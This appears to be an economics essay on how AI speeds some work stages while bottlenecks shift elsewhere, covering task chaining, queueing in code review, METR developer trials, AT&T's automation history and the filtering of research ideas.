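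In their last test, Demirer and colleagues examine whether AI does a smaller share of tasks in more fragmented workflows, controlling for the number and share of suitable tasks. They measure fragmentation as the number of separate pieces of work that would remain if AI did every suitable task in the longest chains possible, divided by the total number of tasks. Each chain counts as one piece, so a five-task workflow with two suitable tasks scores 0.8 if they are adjacent and 1 if they are not.

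In the business processes, an increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation goes with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps that AI does. In the 872 occupations, the estimates range from −0.01 to −0.09, with standard errors of about 0.1, so they are compatible with no effect or a modest one. Demirer and colleagues think the results differ because practitioners recorded the order of the business processes, while the order of the occupations' tasks is a language model's estimate. That is plausible, since the fragmentation measure depends on the order of the whole workflow. But the business-process result also depends on how closely a step's wording must match a task's for the step to take that task's labels. Raising the cut-off from 0.69 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, shrinks the estimate from −0.63 to −0.11. The estimate stays negative at all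 eleven cut-offs they tried, so its direction is more certain than its size.

### How far to trust the sequences and labels

A language model asked to order a list of tasks might place tasks on similar subjects next to each other. Because AI tends to be used more for some subjects than others, this grouping could create blocks of AI use that don't exist in the real work.

Demirer and colleagues check the orderings by repeating the analysis with ten differently worded prompts, which gives similar results. They also shuffle the steps of 345 documented business processes and ask the model to restore the order. It puts 70% of pairs of neighbouring steps in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and recovers the whole sequence in 24% of cases. On eight sets of computer records of completed work, such as loan applications and hospital visits, it orders 79% of all pairs of activities correctly.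 Some of the errors came from misleading labels. In records of travel expenses, the model put "Request Payment" first, as if an employee were asking for money, but it was the second-to-last step, carried out by the finance system.

These are good results for a model that sees only a list of names, but they mostly measure whether it puts two steps in the right order. The tests of chaining depend on which steps are next to each other, and a model could order most pairs correctly and still place the wrong tasks side by side. The checks also don't show that an occupation's tasks form a single sequence. O\*NET's list for allergists includes examining patients, doing research and continuing their education, which hardly follow a fixed order. When Demirer and colleagues keep only tasks that workers do often, the runs of AI use are still longer than in the average reshuffle in eleven of twelve versions,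 but clearly so in only four.

The business processes avoid the problem with ordering, but nobody observed whether the companies use AI for these steps. A step counts as done by AI if people use Claude for an O\*NET task with similar wording. Two neighbouring steps about the same subject may match the same task, or two closely related ones, and so receive the same label. This alone could make the runs longer than expected by chance, even if no company chained any steps together.

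The occupational data show which tasks people discuss with Claude, but not whether one request covered two neighbouring tasks or where a person checked the work, so they never record the chains. The usage data are also from 2025 at the latest, and AI agents can now work on their own for much longer.

### Adoption tests and performance tests

Even perfect data on where people use AI would not settle whether using it on neighbouring tasks brings an extra gain. *Complementarity in Organizations* (Brynjolfsson and Milgrom, 2012) discusses, for companies in general, the two main ways economists test whether practices are complements. In an adoption test, they check whether those who adopt one practice also tend to adopt the other. In a performance test, they measure output and check directly whether adopting both practices together raises it by more than the sum of the gains from adopting each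 alone.

All the evidence from Demirer and colleagues comes from adoption tests, which assume that people who choose well will combine two practices if they are worth more together. Such tests can be used to look for complements without measuring output, which is especially hard to measure in research. But people also adopt two practices together for other reasons.

Suppose that half of all neighbouring pairs of tasks are desk work, and people use AI for each desk task 80% of the time. The other half are practical work, and people use AI for each of those tasks 20% of the time. They decide about each task separately, and using AI for both tasks in a pair brings no extra gain. A researcher who didn't know which pairs were which would find that people use AI for a task 68% of the time if they use it for the neighbour and 32% of the time if they don't, and could mistake this pattern for chaining.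 Reshuffling the tasks would not expose the mistake, because breaking up the pairs would remove the pattern whether or not chaining caused it. Controlling for whether a task suits AI reduces this problem, but only to the extent that the ratings capture what neighbouring tasks share.

Performance tests can go wrong for similar reasons. A team that uses AI for both coding and analysis may get more done because its members are more skilled, rather than because the two uses are complements. Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, show that the direction of the error depends on whether the practices are complements and on how the unobserved benefits of each are correlated. They also find that several methods can be biased in similar ways, so agreement between them is weak evidence that their results are correct. A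 reliable test needs something that changes which practices people adopt but is unrelated to those unobserved benefits.

Masschelein and Moers show in *Testing for Complementarities between Accounting Practices* that performance tests and adoption tests are also likely to detect complements under different conditions. A performance test needs people who use only AI coding or only AI analysis as a comparison, and there would be none if everyone already combined the two because that worked best. An adoption test would find nothing if people chose their tools at random, however large the gain from combining them.

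An experiment could settle much of this for AI research. A company could randomly assign some teams to use AI for two adjacent tasks and others to use it for two non-adjacent tasks, with similar time shares and success rates, and count correct results per hour of human work. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such variation and describe their findings as associations. Their data are consistent with people saving time by chaining neighbouring tasks, but don't show how much time anyone saved.

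### AT&T's telephone operators

Some tasks are linked to almost everything an organisation does, not just to the tasks before and after them. Connecting calls was one such task at AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business for most of the twentieth century. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, study why the company took so long to replace its operators with machines.

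Mechanical telephone switching dates from 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and it replaced its last local operators, on an island off California, in 1978. The company had strong reasons to move faster. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up more than half of its workforce. It had also known since the 1900s that manual switching would not cope with large cities.

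AT&T had built the rest of its business around operators. Manual switching affected its equipment, prices, accounting, billing and dealings with customers. A machine that did only the switching would not have fitted into this system, so AT&T had to adapt the business and the machines to each other before automation could begin. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in a draft of the same paper, use census records to trace the workforce in cities that switched over between 1910 and 1940. The number of operators fell sharply, but the numbers of electrical engineers, mechanics, managers and service inspectors grew.

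These links between tasks explain the first three decades of delay better than the following six. By 1919 AT&T knew how to make the change. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that it was slow to do so after that mainly because machines were not worth installing in small places. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of customers. An exchange with 1,000 customers has about 500,000 pairs to connect, while one with 100,000 has about 5 billion. Operators could manage the smaller exchange but not the larger one, so automation spread only as the machines improved and local markets grew.

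AT&T is a useful case because many of the usual explanations for slow adoption don't apply. It had money, scale and skilled managers, and it made its own equipment. It was also a regulated monopoly, which might have weakened its reasons to cut costs, although Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation encouraged this kind of investment. Still, one company's history can't show how much sooner automation would have started if switching had been less connected to the rest of the business.

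Some technologies needed far fewer changes elsewhere than telephone switching did. Washing machines replaced laundry work without much reorganisation, and farmers quickly adopted hybrid seed corn where it suited local conditions. Barcode scanners were more like telephone switching, because shops needed new inventory systems and suppliers had to print the codes on their packaging. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest looking for highly connected tasks where bottlenecks have formed. In AI research, deciding which experiment to run next may be such a task, since it depends on earlier results, the available computing power and what other teams are doing. An AI that made this decision well might still be of little use until the company changed how it shares results and allocates computing power.

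## Faster coding and the review, testing and release that follow it

In most software teams, one person writes a change, a colleague reviews it, and other people may test and release it. An hour that AI saves the author doesn't give the reviewer an extra hour. The gain from faster coding therefore depends on how much more work people at the later stages can take on.

### The slowest stage

Suppose a team's developers write 8 changes a day, its reviewers can handle 10, its testers 12 and its release engineers 15. The team ships 8 changes a day. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the developers write 16, but the reviewers can still handle only 10, so the team ships 10. It would also ship 10 if coding became a hundred times faster. In the long run, a series of stages can't complete more work than its slowest stage can handle.

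The team gains 25% because its reviewers had room for 25% more changes. This calculation doesn't use the time shares in Amdahl's law. A release engineer whose work takes up only 2% of the team's hours could hold up everybody else.

Doubling the reviewers' capacity without speeding up coding would not raise output. Doubling both coding speed and review capacity would raise output to 12 changes a day, the most the testers can handle. The joint gain of 4 exceeds the sum of the separate gains, 2 and 0, so coding and review are complements by Milgrom and Roberts's definition.

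Real teams are more flexible than this, because most reviewers also write code. If everyone could do every job equally well, the team could move people from coding to review, and Amdahl's law would apply again. But a good reviewer has to know the code, so a team can't move people that freely.

### Why delays grow before the limit

A team that can review 10 changes a day can keep up with 9.5, but each change will take much longer to get through review than it would if fewer came in. Changes arrive in bunches, some need more attention than others, and reviewers can't work ahead when no changes are waiting.

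In the simplest queueing model, changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a day. The reviewers work through them one at a time at an average rate of μ a day, and the length of each review varies at random. Let W be the average number of days from submission to the end of the review, and L the average number of changes in review at any moment. Then L = λW, because λ changes enter each day and each stays for W days. A new change has to wait for about L others and then for its own review, at 1/μ days each, so W = (L + 1)/μ. Putting λW in place of L gives

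W = 1/(μ − λ).

For a team that can review 10 changes a day:

| Changes arriving per day | Share of time reviewers are busy | Average days in review | Average number in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 | 99 |

When arrivals rise 19%, from 8 to 9.5 a day, the average time in review increases from half a day to two days. At 8 a day, the reviewers have nothing to review a fifth of the time, and this slack keeps the queue short.

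When more than 10 changes arrive a day, the backlog keeps growing because the team still completes only 10 a day. With 12 arrivals a day it grows by 2 a day, so after 20 working days about 40 changes are waiting and a new one takes about four days to complete.

The load on reviewers also depends on how often changes come back to them. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. If the example team used to handle 8 rounds a day, an 11.8% increase would bring the load to 8.9 and nearly double the time per round, from 0.5 to 0.95 days, even if the number of changes stayed the same.

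The model assumes that reviewers read every change with the same care, however long the queue. In some of the practitioners' accounts collected in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), reviewers become less thorough and less motivated as the load rises, and may end up approving changes they have barely read. A short queue can therefore mean either that reviewers are keeping up or that they have stopped reviewing properly.

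### Recent studies of review and delivery

Reviewers report that their work has changed. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. The study covers the review stage and relies on self-reports; it did not measure time or volume. Of the 322 respondents who answered questions about how reviewing had changed, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change solved the right problem. More agreed than disagreed that code authors now discuss designs with them less in advance. Some of the thinking that used to come before coding has apparently moved into review. Only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, so people with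 complaints may be overrepresented.

Measured delays have grown too, at least in data from vendors. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites Faros AI, which sells analytics on developers' work. Faros AI used records from 22,000 developers to compare each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI adoption. In the period of high adoption, the median time in review was 441.5% longer, and 31.3% more pull requests (code changes submitted for review) were merged into the shared code without any review. If reviewers were already busy, a small rise in the number of changes could account for the longer review time. In the queueing model, going from 8 to about 9.6 changes a day lengthens it by the same percentage.

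But review capacity isn't always fixed. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports 2025 figures from Faros AI covering more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, and review took 91% longer. To let through nearly twice as many changes, reviewers must have had plenty of slack, worked faster or looked less closely. The same teams completed only 21% more tasks, which suggests that the number of pull requests is a poor measure of finished work.

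### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed record comes from one mid-sized software company, where the chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

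The main outcome, monthly pull requests per active developer, rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. attribute a factor of about 1.46 to AI, but developers chose when to start using it, and stricter comparisons with developers who had not yet started show smaller and less certain gains. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

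Across the company, the number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing rose 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. In the queueing model, this would probably have produced an endless backlog. Instead, the company reviewed differently:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
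| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Together with the growth in volume, these shares imply that people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. Most of that increase came from having more reviewers, because the median reviewer still commented on about three a month. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

The company still merged most of what developers submitted, but a high merge rate is weaker evidence of quality when fewer people are checking. Evidence from after the merge is more useful. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. So quality did not drop suddenly. Perhaps much of the earlier review had caught little of importance, or perhaps the harm takes longer to appear, for example as code that is hard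 to maintain, which these measures would miss.

### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measure the volume of work at six points between writing code and releasing software. They matched GitHub developers who adopted an AI tool with developers who had been similarly active a year earlier. The study covers more than 100,000 people. The table shows the increase in volume 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while supervised agents, such as Claude Code, edit and run code as the developer watches.

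| Output | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Supervised agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | – | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 30% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% |

The model column applies the earlier formula for fixed hours at each stage. Human effort stays the same, the speedup s becomes the factor by which the previous stage's output rises, and the time share a becomes the weight of that output. Demirer and colleagues choose a weight of about 0.75 and a σ of about 0.25 to fit the autocomplete results. The column starts from 228% more lines of code and applies the formula five times.

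With σ this low, more code soon adds little to releases. In the model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9.4%, compared with 9.1% for the tool that people used. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is right, they must also have helped with later stages. Hoffmann and colleagues put σ above 1 for the same tool, but they looked at how maintainers divided their activity. Developers may respond to the tool by coding more even if extra code is a poor substitute for the work of turning it into a release.

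Developers might also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on tools without AI. Commits showed no lasting rise after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, and rose 23% after they adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, compared with 109% for supervised agents.

I would expect the count of releases to understate the gain.

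A project that publishes a new version every month may keep that schedule but put more into each version. The release figures also exclude most developers, because most had published nothing in the weeks before adoption.

More software doesn't necessarily mean more use. Before agents spread, 30,000 to 50,000 new apps appeared on Apple's App Store each month. In April 2026, about 100,000 did. Yet the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on the App Store, Google Play or the Chrome Web Store. The extra apps may be poor, or users may have no more time and attention to give them.

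### Code that passes the tests but not the review

In March, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The pull requests addressed problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores code with automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

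That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so METR expressed the AI results as a share of that baseline. Some of the rejected AI code had poor style or ignored the project's standards, and some broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to feedback, so METR doesn't claim that they couldn't write acceptable code. In a real project, a maintainer would send many of these changes back and the agent would revise them, which adds another review to the queue. If reviewers reject half the changes they review, a team that can do 10 reviews a day accepts 5 changes a day.

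### Why METR had to change its developer trial

METR's randomised trials measure the time a developer spends on a whole task, but not how long the finished work then waits for somebody else. METR (2026) reported in February on a follow-up trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks from 143 open-source repositories. Developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

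With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. The intervals around both estimates include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

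*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's explanation, but the reanalysis can't show how much AI would have helped with the tasks that developers never submitted.

Agents also made it hard to record how long each task took. If a developer runs three agents on three tasks and finishes them all in an hour, logging an hour for each task would count three hours of work instead of one. METR is considering alternatives, including shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and randomising by developer instead of by task. It is also turning to surveys and records of AI use, such as the transcripts behind its estimates of task speedup.

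### Earlier results, and what has changed

METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025, also with experienced open-source developers and randomly assigned tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%), though the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. At the time, leading models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR later found that maintainers would reject much of the code in such solutions, which makes the slowdown a little less surprising.

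Earlier field experiments by Cui and colleagues found that autocomplete increased the volume of developers' output by roughly 26%, according to Demirer and colleagues, whose own estimate for the same tool is similar. A 26% rise in submitted changes would take the example team from 8 a day to just over 10, enough to start a backlog that never clears.

Early studies of open-source projects found signs of this pressure. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, cite a study by Song and colleagues, who found that projects that adopted GitHub Copilot received more code, but people also spent more time coordinating its integration. Song and colleagues measured both code volume and coordination time at the project level, so they could detect extra work for people other than the code's author.

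Since then, agents have gone from suggesting lines of code to submitting whole pull requests. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reports that GitHub counted more than 17 million pull requests from agents in June 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models probably speed developers up materially. The early slowdown is therefore a poor guide to coding today, but review, testing and release have become more important.

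### Can AI do the reviewing and testing?

AI that can write code can also review it. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection. Open-source contributions often wait weeks because maintainers run out of time, whereas an AI reviewer can respond almost at once to any number of changes. If changes don't need human approval, the queue for human reviewers disappears. Some companies already work this way. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction forbidding human review of code, which the company StrongDM gives its agents.

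More often, AI reviews a change first and a person still decides whether to merge it. The queue for human review then shrinks only if AI lets people review faster or reduces the number of review rounds. Xu and colleagues tested this arrangement with Copilot Reviewer, which GitHub introduced in February 2025. They compared 689 maintainers who began using it with 1,902 who did not, across 3,937 projects written mainly in Python.

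After adopting the AI reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Pull requests from human accounts became smaller and merged slightly faster, with a 4.2% higher chance of merging at any given moment. Pull requests from automated accounts merged more slowly, but those accounts were mostly simple programs that follow fixed rules, so the result is weak evidence about coding agents.

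For the example team, 10% more changes would mean 8.8 a day instead of 8. Reviewers would need to work 8% faster to keep the average time in review at half a day. At their current speed, the average would rise to 0.83 days. But the AI reviewer may not have caused the extra submissions. Maintainers who turned it on may have started using coding agents around the same time, and Xu and colleagues could not see which contributors wrote their code with AI. Human submissions also rose only briefly, and later fell below the comparison group's level.

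Newman and colleagues found no correlation between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up. AI review may still help, since the people with the longest queues may be the most likely to try it. But the quality of AI comments is another reason to doubt that it does. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study in which developers rejected 56.3% of 31,073 comments from the AI reviewer CodeRabbit, and even rejected comments take time to read.

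*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) compares 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects, from before and after the projects began using AI reviewers. According to the summary in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, projects that used agents reached decisions faster in some cases, but the quality of review did not improve.

The company that He and colleagues studied offers the best evidence for the optimistic view. AI review spread to most pull requests there and people reviewed a smaller share, but reversals did not increase. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents and found that the odds of a project reversing a merged change ranged from half to 1.31 times the baseline, depending on the agent. A company might reasonably let AI approve routine changes from a reliable agent while having people review the rest.

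Automated tests can't fully replace reviewers, as METR's March study shows. They can also create a bottleneck. If the example team doubles its speed at both coding and review, 16 changes a day reach testers who can handle 12, and a backlog builds up there. An O'Reilly article describes a similar pattern in 28 million automated workflows recorded by CircleCI, a company that runs software builds and tests. Developers were very active on their own working copies of the code, but the flow of changes through the main shared version was flat or falling. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 industry study by DORA, a research programme on software delivery, that associates AI adoption with faster delivery but less stable software. Both findings are correlations, and neither identifies which stage is responsible.

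Some projects limit what enters the review queue instead. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from contributors whom no maintainer has vouched for. In January 2026, the cURL project stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws, after a flood of poor AI-generated reports. These measures protect maintainers' time but risk turning away useful work.

Authors can also do more of the checking before they submit a change. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues found this among the most helpful strategies, along with better organisational support for reviewers. It puts some of the hours that AI saves on coding into review. Suppose authors' checks make each review a third shorter, so that the example team can handle 15 changes a day. With 12 arriving each day, changes would spend an average of a third of a day in review, whereas without the checks the backlog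 would keep growing.

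## Generating, filtering and testing ideas

A research team should expect many of its ideas to fail, whereas a software team can expect to merge most of the changes its developers write. The research team also often has more ideas than it can test, so its output depends on how it generates ideas, filters them and tests the ones that remain. AI has made ideas very easy to generate. *Google on how AI will extend researchers* (Buntz, 2025) reports from Google's research conference that an AI can propose thousands of ideas, but a lab can't test them all.

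### Fifty tests for a thousand ideas

Suppose a team has 1,000 ideas, 1% of which would work, and can test 50 of them. If it picks the 50 at random, it can expect 0.5 successes. Picking at random from 10,000 ideas of the same quality would not change this, because the expected number of successes depends only on the number of tests and the success rate. A filter that doubles the success rate among the tested ideas would raise it to 1.

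Extra ideas can even reduce the number of successes. If only 0.1% of the 9,000 new ideas work, the average success rate falls to 0.19%, and testing 50 ideas at random yields about 0.1 successes on average.

More ideas help when someone can tell which ones are promising. Suppose each idea has a true quality and the filter gives it a score. Both are normally distributed, with correlation R. An idea works if its quality is in the top 1%, and the team tests the 50 highest-scoring ideas.

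| Correlation R between score and quality | Expected successes, 1,000 ideas | Expected successes, 10,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| 0.7 | 6.1 | 17.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 |

Generating ten times as many ideas adds 1.3 successes when the correlation is 0.3 and 11 when it is 0.7. Generating and filtering are therefore complements in Milgrom and Roberts's sense. Starting from 1,000 ideas and a correlation of 0.3, the extra ideas alone add 1.3 successes and raising the correlation to 0.5 alone adds 1.7, but doing both adds 6.

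Generating ideas and testing them are also complements. At a correlation of 0.5, generating ten times as many ideas raises the expected number of successes from 3.6 to 7.9. Running ten times as many tests raises it to about 9, because there are only about 10 good ideas to find. Doing both raises it to 36.

The table doesn't include the time it takes to filter ideas. If a person spends five minutes on each idea, judging 10,000 of them takes 833 hours, more than eight of the 100-hour projects. A large supply of ideas is much more useful if AI can also filter them.

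### Ranking candidates and knowing when to stop

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models a search that needs only one success, such as the search for a molecule that binds to a certain protein. A predictive model, which may be a theory, a scientist's intuition or an AI, gives each candidate a probability of success. The researcher tests the candidates in order, starting with the most likely, and stops at the first success or when the next candidate's chance of success is too low to justify the cost of the test.

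Let pᵢ be the probability that the candidate ranked i succeeds, and let c be the cost of a test as a share of the value of a success. The researcher reaches candidate i only if all the earlier ones fail, so

expected profit = Σ (1 − p₁) · … · (1 − pᵢ₋₁) · (pᵢ − c),

where the sum runs over all candidates for which pᵢ is at least c.

Suppose there are 50 candidates, each with a 1% chance of success, and they are tested one at a time until one succeeds. Each test costs 0.8% of the value of a success. The search succeeds 39% of the time, takes 39 tests on average, and has an expected profit of 8% of the value of a success. If a better model finds 50 candidates with a 2% chance each, the search succeeds 64% of the time and takes 32 tests on average. The expected profit rises nearly fivefold, to 38%, because testing costs had used up most of the expected value of the original search.

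A better predictive model can also make a discovery less likely. Suppose it shows that 10 of the original 50 candidates have a 3% chance of success and the other 40 have a 0.5% chance. Only the 10 are worth testing. The chance of a discovery falls from 39% to 26%, yet the expected profit more than doubles, to 19%, because the researcher no longer pays to test the other 40. The money saved can go to another search. Counting discoveries in one project can therefore understate the value of a good filter.

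Better predictions also affect how a lab should organise its tests. If tests are slow, a lab may have to run all 50 in parallel. If tests are quick, it can run them one at a time and stop at the first success, which saves about 10 tests on average when each candidate has a 1% chance of success and about 18 when each has a 2% chance. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a lab may do well with either slow tests in parallel or fast tests in sequence, and that moving from one to the other takes investment and reorganisation. Without enough testing capacity, a lab may miss much of the gain from better predictions.

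The model assumes that a test never passes a bad idea. If tests wrongly pass 5% of bad ideas, a team that picks 50 at random gets 0.5 real successes and about 2.5 false ones, so only one apparent success in six is real. If it tests the top 50 of 10,000 ideas with a filter whose correlation is 0.5, it gets 7.9 real successes and 2.1 false ones, so a good filter also makes a positive test result more reliable.

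### A better test against a faster one

Drug research shows that generating more candidates can fail to lower the cost of each success when the tests don't predict well. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the number of drug-like molecules chemists could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s, and that the cost of screening molecules against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose almost a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

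Scannell and Bosley's explanation relies on what they call predictive validity, the correlation between a test's result and the outcome that matters, such as whether the drug works in patients. Their model is the same as the one used for the table above, with a screening test as the filter. They find that increasing the correlation by 0.1 can often raise the share of good candidates among those that pass by more than screening ten times as many candidates would.

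For example, suppose 1% of candidates are good and the screen passes the best 1 in 10,000. At a correlation of 0.4, about 21% of those that pass are good. If the lab screens ten times as many candidates and passes the best 1 in 100,000, the share rises to 28%. If it instead screens the original number but raises the correlation to 0.5, the share rises to 35%.

The comparison comes out differently when the filter is less selective. For a team that tests 50 of 1,000 ideas at a correlation of 0.3, having ten times as many ideas raises the expected number of successes from 1.9 to 3.2, while increasing the correlation to 0.4 raises it only to 2.7. A research group with a modest list of ideas may therefore gain more from lengthening the list than from slightly improving the filter, provided the filter already has some predictive value. At a correlation near zero, even a thousand times as many ideas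 would bring almost no benefit.

Several weaker filters are a poor substitute for one accurate filter. Scannell and Bosley consider a search in which a tenth of candidates are good and each filter passes the top tenth. A single filter with a correlation of 0.9 with the final outcome needs 14 candidates for each good one it finds. Two filters at 0.7 need 33 and three at 0.6 need 70, and the candidates that pass these weaker filters are less likely to be good. A second filter can make the selection worse if it mostly repeats the first and has little relation to the final outcome. The same could happen if a second AI with similar training ranked the ideas that the first had picked.

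Scannell and Bosley suggest that drug research got harder partly because the most predictive tests led to good treatments. There was then less reason to work on the diseases those tests were for, and researchers were left with diseases whose tests predict badly. This is a hypothesis, and their model shows only that small declines in predictive validity could explain the rising cost of drug research. Something similar could happen in AI research if agents quickly find the improvements that small experiments can detect and leave the ones that show up only in large training runs.

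### What AI has changed in the sciences

According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that validating an idea by experiment remains expensive and slow. A longer list of untested ideas still helps scientists who can tell which ones are promising.

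OpenAI analysed more than 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists who had applied for free access to ChatGPT. According to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*, over two thirds used it to generate or refine ideas. In a separate survey of 251 scientists, respondents estimated that without AI, generating ideas would take twice as long and programming almost three times as long. About 45% said that having to check or correct the answers limited their usefulness. People who apply for an AI tool probably like AI more than most scientists do, so these figures may be too high for science as a whole.

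AI can also improve the filter by making a first look at an idea quicker. The economist Jason Fletcher describes this in *AI-integrated research; a novel tradeoff and partial solution (part 1 of n)*. Economists used to spend a lot of time gathering and cleaning data before they knew whether a project was promising. Coding agents have cut that time to almost nothing, so Fletcher can now look into many more projects, but he has no more time to finish them. In the model's terms, he runs the same number of tests with a better filter. He may complete as many papers as before, with fewer dead ends among them.

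AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is probably the best-known filter of this kind. By 2020, some 50 years of laboratory work had determined about 170,000 protein structures, and AlphaFold has now predicted over 200 million. In *Does AI speed up research?*, futureecon and Iyer point out that AlphaFold left the laboratory work itself largely unchanged, but made it far easier to see which proteins were likely to succeed before anyone made them. Because such tools need a lot of data on past results, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, expect the returns to AI to differ across fields and stages of research.

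Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a *Nature* analysis of 41 million papers. The analysis found that scientists who adopted AI tools published three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics under study shrank by nearly 5%, and researchers' engagement with one another's work fell by 22%. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, so AI probably doesn't account for the whole difference in output.

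A narrower range of topics matters because the table is based on the assumption that each new idea is a separate chance of success. If 10,000 ideas are 1,000 ideas in ten versions each, a filter has no more good ideas to find than it would among 1,000, and the 50 highest scores might belong to versions of only five ideas. UA.News cites the research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik, who warns that asking AI for ideas could draw researchers towards topics that are already popular.

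AI may also have made the quality of a paper's writing less useful to readers as a filter. Persuasion describes a study in *Science* of more than two million preprints, which found that researchers who used language models posted 36% to 60% more manuscripts. Papers with more complex writing used to be more likely to be published, but among papers written with AI, they were less likely to be. futureecon and Iyer think losing this sign of quality matters little, since good prose mostly reflected an author's time, money and native language.

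Aidan Toner-Rodgers's widely cited 2024 paper on AI and materials discovery is no evidence on any of this, because MIT has disowned it.

### Can AI tell which ideas will work?

If AI could predict which ideas will work, the ability to filter ideas would no longer be scarce, and testing them would matter more. Machine learning is a good field for studying this because tests of most ideas produce a score.

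*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two competing ideas from conference papers would do better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models at the time did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to look up related papers chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 new pairs. On 45 pairs about language processing, it chose correctly in 29 (64.4%), while the majority vote of five experts was correct in 22 (48.9%). With so few pairs, the size of the lead is very uncertain.

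Papers usually report that the authors' own method performed best, so a system might score well by learning to recognise the new method. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer. Still, their test on unpublished ideas, where accuracy was 63.6%, is closer to real use.

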